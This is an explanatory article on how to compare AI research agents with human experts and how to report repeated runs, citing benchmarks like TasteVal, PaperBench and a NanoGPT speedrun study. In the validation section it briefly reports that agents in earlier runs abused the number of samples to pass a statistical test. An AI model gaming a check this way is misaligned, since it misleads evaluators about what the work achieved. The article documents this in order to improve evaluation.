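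Evaluators who have made several runs can compare individual attempts more fairly by reporting the share of runs that beat the expert. Suppose an expert scores 0.6 on the task where the example agent scored 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.1. The agent's best run easily beats the expert, but it is the only one of the five that does. The expert's score also comes from a single attempt, and more agent runs can't show whether it was unusually high or low for that expert.

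### The case for comparing them

Agent runs are cheap, and a laboratory can make many at once. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with experts at planning machine learning experiments. Including GPU time, an expert attempt cost \$9,123 on average and a run by the best model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, cost \$282. A laboratory could therefore buy 32 agent runs for the price of one expert attempt, and comparing the expert with a single run would leave out 31 of them.

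An expert's single attempt also contains many smaller ones. METR interviewed two contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun about their records. One record took about 25 hours, including about 20 spent exploring ideas that mostly failed. For another, the contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and one worked. The expert kept the best idea and discarded the rest, much as an evaluator keeps the best of several agent runs.

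Agents also discard ideas within a run, which weakens this argument. It still justifies some extra runs when an agent tries fewer ideas per run than a human does per attempt. On TasteVal, experts proposed an average of 49 experiments per attempt and Opus 5.5 proposed 24, so two agent runs produced about as many proposals as one expert attempt.

If the cost is the same, a buyer also has no reason to care whether retries happen inside or outside the agent's harness.

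### The case against

Experts benefit from retrying too, and they remember what they learned. TasteVal's participants had to describe each experiment in writing, and an automatic monitor rejected descriptions that broke its rules. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours of their attempts than in the first ten. A second attempt at the same task would start with that experience but cost another \$9,123, so this objection matters much more for comparisons per attempt than per dollar.

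An expert also usually chooses one solution to submit without knowing its hidden score, while the evaluator often uses that score to pick the agent's best run.

A higher score may not mean a better solution. On *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, most runs that scored above the human reference solution missed a required threshold on at least one metric or workload. Picking the agent's highest-scoring run could therefore credit it with beating the human when its solution fails the task.

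Finally, an evaluator may choose k after seeing the results, and can always report a win by running the agent until it beats the expert. If the two are equally good, the agent wins on its first run half the time and at least once in eight runs 89% of the time.

### Four ways to match the two sides

Suppose an agent scores half a standard deviation below an expert on average, and both have normally distributed scores with the same spread. An expert attempt takes eight hours, while an agent run takes two hours and costs 1/32 as much. The table shows how often the agent's chosen run beats the expert's chosen attempt. In the last column, either side, if it has more than one attempt, chooses with a selector whose estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the true scores.

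| Match | Agent runs | Expert attempts | Agent wins, perfect selector | Agent wins, weaker selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attempts | 1 | 1 | 36% | 36% |
| Equal hours | 4 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| Equal cost | 32 | 1 | 92% | 65% |
| Best of 8 on both sides | 8 | 8 | 28% | 35% |

The agent is the same in every row. Comparing it with humans at equal attempts measures how well it does per try, and comparing at equal cost measures whether it is good value. The agent is less likely to win when both sides get eight attempts than when each gets one, because it is the weaker side and relies more on luck, and the best of eight scores varies less than a single score.

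Even when the human and the agent get equal time, the evaluator's choice of time limit can determine which one wins. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research agents, reports that agents from 2024 and 2025 beat experts on AI research tasks when time budgets were short and lost to them when budgets were long.

Giving an agent the same budget as a human can allow an impractical number of runs. In *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark of building engineering, an average agent run cost \$0.58 and took nine minutes, while engineers reported working 8 to 160 hours per task. At \$150 an hour, even an eight-hour job costs as much as about 2,000 agent runs. But someone would have to check those runs, and if each check takes an engineer half an hour, the same money covers only 16. *Buildrix* avoids the problem by comparing agents' average scores with the engineers' scores. Agents averaged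 78 and engineers 84, and agents matched or beat the engineer on three of eight tasks.

### Best of three people is not one person's best of three

Evaluators usually ask three experts to do a task once each, rather than asking one expert to do it three times, and report the highest score. That score measures the performance of the best expert in the group.

Suppose experts differ in ability with a standard deviation of 0.15, and each person's attempts vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of three people scores 0.15 above the average expert. The best of three attempts by one average expert scores only 0.08 above it, if the expert learns nothing between attempts. In general, the gains are

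$$e_k\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\quad\text{and}\quad e_k\,b$$

where a is the spread between people, b is the spread between one person's attempts, and $e_k$ is again the expected maximum of k standard normal values.

Both human figures are correct, but only the second shows the effect of one person retrying. An agent's best-of-3 corresponds to that figure because all its runs come from the same model. The closest equivalent to using three different people would be one run each by three different models.

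*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) avoids this problem by setting the pass mark for six RE-Bench tasks at the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent as good as the experts would pass in about half its runs, but would beat the best of three experts in only a quarter of them. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

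### PaperBench: three people against one model

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents and people to replicate machine learning papers without using the original code. A model graded the results against detailed lists of requirements. For the human baseline, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four papers, with three independent attempts at each. Participants were assigned the papers they felt most confident about and could use AI assistants.

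The participants worked part-time over four weeks. After one week, the researchers graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best performer on each paper continue. The later human scores therefore come from people selected for a strong start. One attempt ended after 24 hours, which left three papers for the main comparison.

On those three papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4% on average after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The o1 figure appears to be an average over three runs, so only the human score is a best-of-3. The paper's full results allow a rough correction. In 12-hour runs on all 20 papers, o1 averaged 24.4% with the same harness. Taking its best run on each paper would have raised this to 29.8%. A similar gain on the three shared papers would put o1 at about 32% and close just over a third of the gap.

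The time limits also differed. joelbkr notes that humans had four times as long as the agents, which is true of the standard 12-hour runs. But Starace and colleagues also ran o1 for 36 hours and plotted that run against the human attempts. In that comparison, humans had only a third more time. The human hours include time when experiments ran unattended.

More time would probably not have changed the result for o1. It was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours. At \$150 an hour, 48 hours of human work costs \$7,200, which would pay for the model calls in 18 of the 12-hour o1 runs at about \$400 each. PaperBench does not show how the best of 18 runs would have compared with the humans.

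The human lead was also measured against an old model, o1. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that its agent scored 57% or 61% on one of the 20 papers, depending on the underlying model. The three 12-hour o1 runs averaged 38% on the same paper.

### The budget at which humans catch up

METR's expenditure horizon compares agents with humans without fixing a number of attempts. It is the largest budget at which an agent achieves at least as much as a human would with the same money. If $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ are the agent's and the human's scores after spending x, METR defines it as

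$$\sup\{x\ge 0 : s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}$$

where sup means the upper limit of the set. The definition assumes that agents make faster progress at first and humans overtake them later.

For the NanoGPT speedrun, METR had to estimate the cost of human progress. The two contributors it interviewed estimated that they had spent about 142 hours on six records, which together cut training time by 9.8%. METR also had a model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then scaled these estimates up by 58% to match the interviews. It settled on about 16 hours, or \$2,500, for each 1% improvement.

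At that price, four of the six models had expenditure horizons ranging from \$600 to \$3,300. The other two, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had horizons of zero because their gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again. The next table shows how the two highest values change with the assumed price.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | \$120 | \$160 |
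| \$2,500 | \$3,300 | \$2,300 |
| \$10,000 | \$14,400 | \$9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the price of human progress raises the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120 and changes which model is ahead, so neither model's horizon means much unless the price is stated. The \$14,400 figure also exceeds the budget of about \$10,000 per run, so it presumably depends on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have made no further progress.

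The human price also has a selection problem, because it includes failed ideas by people who set records but not the hours of people who tried and never set one. Ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speedup, which METR takes as some reassurance that the missing group is small. Any missing hours make human progress look too cheap and the agents' horizons too short. METR also counts GPU costs for agents but not for humans, though this matters less because the two contributors spent little on GPUs.

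At the horizon, using the agent saves no money, because a human would have achieved the same result for the same amount. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for \$500 and then makes no more progress, while a human would have to spend \$2,500 to find the same improvement. The agent's horizon is \$2,500, but a laboratory saves money only if it stops the agent earlier, and it saves the most, \$2,000, by stopping at \$500.

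If the apple-picking model is right, an agent given a second \$500 run would mostly find what it found in the first, rather than add another 1%. Best-of-k would then stop being good value well before the laboratory had used up the budget for one expert attempt, and the laboratory should spend the rest on people.

### TasteVal: the best expert against an average run

TasteVal gives the advantage to the experts by comparing the best expert attempt on each task with the average of six runs per model. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two per task. The expert or model only designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same separate agent writes and runs the code for everyone. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours of computing over 120 hours of elapsed time.

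The main measure is the compute multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of whichever side did worse and compare how much GPU time each side needed to reach it. If the expert needed all 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. For each score, the human curve uses the least GPU time any expert on the task needed, so it may be better than every individual expert's curve.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its final improvement over a weak starting solution was 1.14 times that of the best expert (1.01 to 1.31). One run from a model only as good as the experts would beat the best of two experts a third of the time, so this result is much stronger evidence than a best-of-8 win over one attempt. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.0 also had multipliers above 1 in the standard setup, but their confidence intervals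 included 1.

The conditions also differed in other ways. Experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, but they were paid to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Models had no token limit. The monitor rejected 5.6 experiments per expert attempt and 0.5 per Opus 5.5 run, mostly because the experts' descriptions left out details. Jaffe and Sherburn don't treat this as clear evidence of a handicap, since rejected experiments used no GPU time.

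Both the experts and the agents could also see a reliable validation score, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had been given the scoring method, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with experts who also lacked it.

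Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending for four tasks. On all four, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at lower cost throughout. The curves never cross within the budgets tested, so the expenditure horizon is undefined. In such cases, METR suggests comparing what each side spends to reach the same score.

None of this settles how to compare humans and agents on research without a score. In a six-day study described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams working on open problems. The original paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), found that the agents could do all the engineering, but experts rejected both resulting papers for lack of substantive progress. The organisers also extended the agents' deadline, which matters when comparing them with the human teams.

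### What a fair comparison must state

A report that compares agents with humans should give:

- the number of attempts on each side, including unreported ones, and whether the evaluator fixed it in advance
- whether the human attempts came from one person or several, and how the evaluator recruited them
- the hours and money each side was allowed and actually used, including experiments and checking
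- who or what chose the best attempt on each side, and whether they could see the true scores
- any AI tools, feedback, preparation or extra time that only one side had
- the share of single runs that beat a single human attempt, next to any best-of-k result

A report could describe the comparison like this: "We planned eight runs per task. The run with the best hidden score beat one attempt by one expert on 17 of 20 tasks. If the agent and the expert were equally able, we would expect it to win about 18. Single runs beat the expert's attempt 45% of the time. Eight runs cost \$432 and the expert attempt cost \$1,224."

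## How do published AI research benchmarks report repeated runs?

Published AI research benchmarks have no common rule for reporting repeated runs. Some report the average of three runs, some a single run, and some only the best run, without saying how many others there were. Agent evaluations in general have no common rule either. Bjarnason and colleagues note that many papers give pass@1 as their only metric, often from a single run, and rarely state the number of runs.

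Two recent evaluations report repeated runs differently. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can carry out one step of a real research project. It uses 75 requests from researchers' own sessions with AI agents, with the project files restored to their state at the time of each request. It checks each result against a list of about 16 yes-or-no requirements and reports an average over three runs. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (Prime Intellect, August 2026), the full account of the 153 runs on the NanoGPT optimizer track, ranks models by their best run.

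The table compares these two with PostTrainBench and two kinds of evidence from the main NanoGPT speedrun.

| Evaluation | Runs per task (n) | Figure reported | Who selects | Budget per run | Interval | Single-run score given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARE-bench, by Lin and colleagues | 3 | mean (k = 1) | nobody, since the agent delivers once | 30 minutes to 48 hours, depending on the task | SD across the three rounds | yes |
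| PostTrainBench, by Rank and colleagues | 3 for frontier agents in their developers' own harnesses, 1 for most others | mean (k = 1) | the agent, which submits one model | 10 hours on one H100 | SD across runs where n = 3 | yes |
| NanoGPT study, by METR | 1 | best solution so far within the run, re-measured | METR, by repeated timing | up to \$10,000 and 5 days | ±1 SD of timing noise | yes, from one run |
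| Speedrun records that credit an AI agent, reviewed by METR | unknown | fastest accepted program | the contributors | undisclosed | none for variation between runs | no |
| Optimizer speedrun, by Prime Intellect | at least 3 for most entries | best run (k not stated) | Prime Intellect, after about 24 hours | 0.6 to 8.7 days on eight H200s | none for individual entries | no |

Each of these headline figures is either a typical run's score or the best score from an unknown number of runs, so none estimates best-of-k for a stated k above 1. Some evaluators report more detail. Li and colleagues gave both the mean and the best of three runs for AutoLab, and Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on TasteVal and reported 95% confidence intervals.

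### What "±" means with three runs

On PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 23.2 ± 1.8%. The 1.8 is the standard deviation across three runs of the full benchmark, a measure of how much the scores vary between runs. The standard error of the average is 1.8/√3, or about 1.0. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual two. The interval is about 19% to 28%, which contains the average scores of the next four agents.

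Three runs in one harness and a single run in another are also too few to compare the two. Rank and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.5 as effectively equal in Anthropic's Claude Code (17.1%) and the open-source OpenCode (17.3%). The first figure is an average of three runs with an SD of 4.5 points, and the second comes from one run. If OpenCode scores vary as much, the difference has a standard error of 5.2 points, so the two harnesses could be equal or differ by several points.

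When a results table gives no spread, readers can miss how much a ranking depends on one run. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer PostTrainBench results for one of the four starting models, Qwen3-4B, to two decimal places but with no spread. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.48% and Kimi K3 scored 30.30%, while the official tuned version of Qwen3-4B scored 44.81%. Kimi K3's average includes a zero on BFCL, a test of function calling (writing correctly formatted requests to other software), on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5%. If Kimi K3 had matched that score, its average under the benchmark's weights would have been about 37.3%, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

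On ARE-bench, the strongest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, met every requirement in 66.2 ± 5.4% of cases. Lin and colleagues calculate this spread from the totals of three 75-task rounds, although they have 225 separate results. Using all 225 gives a standard error of at most 3.2 points for these 75 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.9%, which is 9.3 points lower, or just over two standard errors of the difference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, in third and fourth place, are only 1.8 points apart and can't be ranked. None of these error estimates includes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

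Lin and colleagues describe their average as a pass@1 score, which suits a researcher who asks for one repair or one table and uses the result. But an average alone reveals little about how much retrying helps. GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 149 of 225 runs, with three runs per task. Depending on how those successes were distributed across tasks, it solved between 67% and 100% of the tasks at least once, and between 0% and 65% of them all three times. Reporting the number of successes on each task would give both figures exactly, without any new runs.

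The definition of success can matter more than the number of runs. When Lin and colleagues counted only the explicit delivery requirements and general professional norms, Kimi-K3 succeeded in 69.8% of runs. When they also counted requirements from earlier requests and from the project's files, it succeeded in 28.4% of the same runs. Its standard deviation between rounds was only 2.3 points on the full checklist. GPT-6.1-Sol met 92.7% of individual requirements on average, so a benchmark that gave partial credit would score the same work much higher.

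### Best runs in reports that use averages

A paper can report averages in its tables but highlight a best run in its abstract. Rank and colleagues report in their abstract that Google's Gemma-3-4B scored 89% on BFCL after GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained it, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version. Across all four starting models, the same agent averaged 30.8% on BFCL, with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. A spread this large means that its runs scored either very high or close to zero. One run at 89% and two at 1.5%, the score of the untrained models, would produce almost exactly these figures. So the 89% is probably from a successful run, not the agent's average on Gemma.

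Rank and colleagues highlight two more cases in which an agent beat the official model. In one, an agent reached 91% on BFCL with SmolLM3-3B, compared with 84% for the official version. In the other, the score was 33% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 31%. Their results table covers 22 agent configurations, ten with three runs and 12 with one. That makes about 42 runs for each pair of starting model and test, and the highlighted scores are among the highest of these. The leads of 22 and 7 points on BFCL are large enough to be interesting, but the two-point lead on GPQA could easily be luck, since the agents' average GPQA scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 2.4 to 11.4 points.

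Rank and colleagues caution that the official models have to do many things well, while each agent trained its model for a single test. If a judge model finds that an agent trained on test questions or submitted a different model, they still count the run in the averages but give it the untrained model's score.

### Older benchmarks and where they stand

Papers often report headline figures without the number of runs. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports in its abstract that the best setup, OpenAI's o1-preview in a harness called AIDE, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of 75 Kaggle competitions. One pass over 75 competitions can give 16.0% (12 medals) or 17.3% (13 medals), but not 16.9%, so the figure must be an average over several passes, unless some competitions were left out of the count.

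For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues averaged three runs per paper for o1 but used the best of three for their human score. Lin and colleagues cite a newer figure, Qwen's report of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, from an easier variant called PaperBench Code-Dev. This variant grades an agent's code without running it or checking whether it reproduces the paper's results, so the score is not comparable with o1's 24.4% on the full benchmark.

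RE-Bench reports curves as well as single scores. According to METR, both RE-Bench and PaperBench plot agents' and humans' scores against time or spending, and the agent and human curves cross. METR adds that most AI research benchmarks have no human baseline, or have only one, measured at 8 or 40 hours.

NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, gives agents about 2.7 days on a machine with eight H100s and no internet access. According to Prime Intellect's summary, agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. To compare that figure with a best-run ranking, a reader would need to know whether it describes an average run or the best one.

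### System cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. METR notes that the system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 report AI research benchmarks with pass-or-fail thresholds. These thresholds are based on how long people take, on average, to reach a certain score.

The choice between mean and best run is especially important when scoring uses a pass threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, the five example runs would fail on their mean but pass on their best run. A run scoring 0.9 would count as a failure, just like one scoring 0.2. METR prefers continuous scores because they can distinguish two models with fewer runs.

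Budgets in system cards can also be much smaller than those in outside studies. Prime Intellect reports that Anthropic's internal research evaluation has agents optimize a model on a machine without GPUs, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes work on the NanoGPT speedrun with one H100 for less than a day. Fable 5's best run in Prime Intellect's study had eight H200s for 8.7 days, or about 1,670 GPU hours, roughly 70 times what one GPU provides in a day.

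Some of the evidence in these cards comes from surveys and self-reports rather than runs. METR cites a survey in the Mythos Preview card in which 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness. The card also includes a self-reported productivity gain of about fourfold, with a warning to interpret it cautiously.

### How many runs lie behind Prime Intellect's ranking?

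Prime Intellect gave each agent eight H200 GPUs, a training script and no internet access. The goal was to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible, mainly by improving the optimizer. Agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the latest human record claim was 2,600. Fable 5 came first with 2,726 steps, which closes 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and the human claim.

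The ranking doesn't include run counts. Prime Intellect says it launched at least three runs "for most runs", apparently meaning most combinations of model and harness. It compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. Three runs for each of the 20 entries would make 60, but the study included 153. The other 93 could be extra attempts, runs in harnesses that the ranking doesn't list, or tests of different settings. Published traces include two combinations without their own entries, Kimi K3 in Claude Code and Opus 5 in Prime Agent. Fable 5 also had a few extra runs to compare reasoning settings.

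The run counts are probably unequal, and the ranking doesn't show by how much. Prime Intellect has published a ledger of every run, so readers can check the counts.

Unequal numbers of runs could change much of the ranking. Two runs of the same model and harness were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 48 steps. The best of three runs would then be 41 steps better than an average run, and the best of eight 68 steps better, so a model with eight runs would gain about 28 steps over an equally good model with three. Twelve of the 18 gaps between neighboring entries are smaller than that.

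Fable 5's final lead of 194 steps over Opus 5 is too large to be explained by the number of runs alone. If the spread stayed the same in longer runs, even 100 runs against three would add only about 80 steps. But Prime Intellect's results show that the two models also had very different amounts of time.

| Model | Record at 24 hours | Final record | Agent time in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
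| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 in Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |

After 24 hours, Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35 steps, less than the typical difference between two runs of one model. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro fell from third at 24 hours to seventh in the final ranking, while Opus 4.8 rose from tenth to fifth. Two entries at the bottom of the ranking stopped after 0.6 days, so they have no 24-hour record.

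Prime Intellect also compares the models' best runs at equal time, equal numbers of experiments and equal output tokens. Fable 5 and Opus 5 lead on all three, which supports their place at the top. However, the comparisons equalize only the budget of each chosen run, not the number of runs it was chosen from.

The agent time in the table also leaves out the runs that Prime Intellect stopped. If Fable 5 had just three runs, the two stopped runs used about two more days, for a total of at least 10.7 days. Choosing which run to continue after 24 hours saves a lot of compute, but the final record doesn't estimate the best of three full-length runs, because a stopped run might have overtaken the winner later.

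During the study, Prime Intellect adjusted the program that launches and restarts agents, and one change affected how agents could start helper agents. It saw no major impact, but some models reacted differently to errors and restarts. It kept the "healthiest" run in each case, a choice that a user whose agent crashes doesn't have.

### What the validation does and doesn't correct

Prime Intellect accepts a record only if the agent's program trains eight times from fixed random seeds and its average loss is below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the target of 3.28. A program that only just matches the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect introduced such limits because agents in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

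This check protects against a lucky measurement of one program, but it can't correct for the number of agent runs.

The public leaderboard accepts the baseline program at 3,250 steps, but it needs 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter rule. The human figure of 2,600 comes from a claim that was still awaiting acceptance. If the human program also needed 40 more steps under the stricter rule, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap instead of 82%.

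One of the main differences between models was how they handled noise. Most found similar ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. Weaker models rejected ideas after a single test or mistook their own bugs for evidence against an idea, and Grok 4.5 twice discarded the same useful change this way. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and ran all eight only when the result looked worth the extra runs. They also retried failed ideas after the program had changed, and Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had abandoned.

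Reports need to define what they count as a run. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports about 10,000 runs by two agents, using about 14,000 H200 hours. These were training runs within the agents' sessions, not independent attempts by an agent. The best result was 2,930 steps by Opus 4.7, compared with a human baseline of 2,990 at the time. The newer Opus 4.8 reached only 3,018 in the August study, but it had no internet access, so the two results don't show that the newer model is worse.

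Prime Intellect could make its ranking fairer without new runs by using the 24-hour records from all runs. Suppose a model had six runs with records of 3,010, 3,060, 3,080, 3,100, 3,120 and 3,140 steps. Its best record is 3,010 and its mean is 3,085. The subset estimator, with the order reversed because fewer steps are better, gives a best-of-3 of 3,040. One could then compare that figure directly with the best record of a model that had only three runs, as long as both models' runs used the same harness and settings.

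### A reporting checklist

Reports on repeated agent runs should give:

- what counts as a run, and how many runs each model had, including crashed, stopped and unlisted ones
- the figure reported (a mean, an observed maximum or an estimate of best-of-k), with the same k for every model
- the single-run score next to any best result, including best results in the abstract
- who or what chose the winning run, when, and with which information
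- the budget allowed and used, both for the winning run and for all runs together
- what each interval covers: differences between runs, measurement noise or the choice of tasks
- the definition of success, and any changes to the harness or rules during the study
- the score of every run on every task, so that readers can calculate the figures that the report leaves out

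## Should claims about AI research capability rest on the best run or the typical run?

Whether to use the best run or the typical run depends mostly on how easy it is to tell a good result from a bad one. If checking is easy and one success is enough, the best of many runs shows what an agent can do. If a project needs many steps to succeed in a row and nobody checks them along the way, the typical run is a better guide.

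### The case for large budgets and many runs

A risk assessment has to cover what an agent can achieve over many runs, because a developer can start thousands of them. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that METR quotes, cite AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems. Its accuracy was close to 0% without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would have concluded that AlphaCode could solve almost none of the problems.

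joelbkr argues that many benchmarks understate ability because agents do too little work on each task. By the post's definition, an agent has adequate labor if it can spend tokens until its score levels off, or until it has cost more than a person would for the same task. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars per run. The benchmark's author estimates that a person would need a few hours per problem, which would cost hundreds of dollars. joelbkr thinks recent models would probably do much better with a comparable budget, but gives no measurements.

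McFadyen and colleagues compare testing a model on a small token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The model may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

These arguments support large budgets, but not necessarily best-of-k. An evaluator can also give each run a large budget and report the average score. METR's time horizon works roughly this way. METR gives models enough tokens for their success rate to level off, and the horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

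Rare successes may also show what the next model will do reliably. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models solved more tasks, and on five of six benchmarks they also solved the tasks they could solve more consistently. If a model solves a task in one run out of twenty, its successor could therefore solve it most of the time, though the study didn't test this directly.

Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from AlphaCode that if accuracy keeps rising with more retries, a high score may only reflect how many retries someone paid for. A commenter on joelbkr's post expects returns from best-of-k to be logarithmic at best, so each further gain would take several times as many runs as the last.

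### The case for the typical run

Bjarnason and colleagues come closest to this position. They recommend always reporting pass@1 as the expected performance, but alongside pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one. For one of their agents, pass@5 was 24.9 percentage points higher than pass@1, so a headline figure based on five tries would greatly overstate what a user gets from one.

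The argument for relying on the typical run is stronger for autonomous research than for software repairs. An agent that runs a whole project has to choose a question, build and run an experiment, and interpret the results, and a mistake at any step can spoil everything after it. Many of the results also take a lot of work to check. The highest score is the easiest figure to inflate, since a developer can raise it just by making more runs.

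The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* recommends halting development when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, reaches two months. This safety trigger is based on the typical run, so it would come later than one based on best-of-k. A laboratory that made four runs per task and could recognize success would succeed on 94% of the tasks that a single run completes half the time, and on about half of the tasks that a single run completes only 16% of the time.

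### The case for reporting the whole curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve over a range of budgets. The upper end of the curve shows what a well-resourced laboratory or attacker could achieve, and the lower end shows what is available to people with little money. The curve also shows whether a model was still improving when the budget ran out, in which case its final score is a lower bound on what it could achieve with more.

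METR's survey of metrics takes a similar view for scores that keep rising with spending, but doesn't recommend any one metric.

A curve doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because someone still has to choose a point on it. One approach METR describes is to assign a dollar value to the score and find the budget that gives the user the highest net value after costs. The better agent can then depend on how much the user values the score. Of the two agents in the discussion of budgets, agent A scores 0.5 for \$54 and gains 0.1 with every tenfold increase in spending, while agent B scores 0.4 for \$54 and gains 0.3. If each 0.1 of score is worth \$100 to the user, the best budget is about \$43 for A and \$130 for B, and A is the better choice, with a net value of \$447 compared with \$384. If each 0.1 is worth \$1,000, the best budgets rise to about \$430 and \$1,300, and B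 is better, with a net value of about \$6,800 compared with \$5,500.

### How much can a check cost?

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance per run of writing a faster version of a kernel, a small program that does one computation on a chip. A test script can take seconds to time each new kernel and check its output against the original's. At \$54 per run, 100 runs cost \$5,400 and have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one faster kernel. The laboratory can then use that kernel for years, and the failed runs don't matter. In this case best-of-k describes a real capability, and the 5% success rate mainly determines how much it costs to get a faster kernel.

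Some mathematical results are similar, because a proof only has to be found once. METR notes that OpenAI reported its model's chance of solving the Erdős unit-distance problem, a question in geometry, with different amounts of computing power. Checking such a proof takes experts' time, but usually much less than finding it.

Checking costs put a limit on this argument. Let $c$ be the cost of a run, $v$ the cost of checking it, $p$ the chance that it succeeds and $H$ the cost of an expert who always succeeds. The cost per success is $(c+v)/p$, so the agent is cheaper than the expert only if

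$$v < pH - c$$

If a run costs \$54 and an expert costs \$1,224 for the same task, the agent is cheaper only if checking each run costs less than a limit that depends on how often it succeeds. That limit is \$558 if the agent succeeds half the time (3.7 hours for an expert reviewer paid \$150 an hour), \$191 if it succeeds one time in five (76 minutes), and \$7 if it succeeds one time in twenty (3 minutes). Rare successes are therefore useful when a script can recognize them, but not when someone has to read a paper to find out whether it is right.

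If the user instead tries the agent once and has the expert redo the work when it fails, the total is $c+v+(1-p)H$, which is below $H$ under the same condition. METR reports that GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of professional work, uses measures of this kind, which include the costs of review and rework.

These calculations assume that the check never accepts a wrong result. If it sometimes does, false successes can outnumber real ones when real successes are rare.

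### Ten steps in a row

Now suppose that a research project has ten steps, that each succeeds 80% of the time, and that a mistake in any of them ruins the result. With no checks between steps, the whole project succeeds with probability

$$0.8^{10}=0.11$$

If a perfect check follows each step and the agent can retry a failed step once, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the project succeeds with probability

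$$(1-0.2^2)^{10}=0.96^{10}=0.66$$

The table compares these with other arrangements. In the rows with checks between steps, the agent stops when a step fails its check and has no retries left.

| Arrangement | Chance of a correct result | Average number of step attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11% | 10 |
| Perfect check after each step, one retry | 66% | 10 |
| Perfect check after each step, two retries | 92% | 12 |
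| Check that catches half of the failures, one retry | 28% | 11 |
| Ten complete runs, perfect check at the end | 68% | 100 |

Checking each step raises the chance of success from 11% to 66% with almost no extra attempts, because the agent stops early on projects that have already failed. Ten complete runs with a single check at the end do about as well but take ten times as much work. If nobody can check the final result either, the ten runs contain about one correct result on average, and a random pick has an 11% chance of being correct.

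Each step's pass@2 of 96% would be a misleading score here, because without checks nobody knows which attempt to keep or when to retry.

The last few points of reliability also matter most in long projects, and METR mentions this as a reason to measure reliability on a different scale. In a ten-step project, raising each step's success rate from 95% to 100% raises the project's chance of success from about 60% to 100%, while raising it from 40% to 45% leaves that chance near zero.

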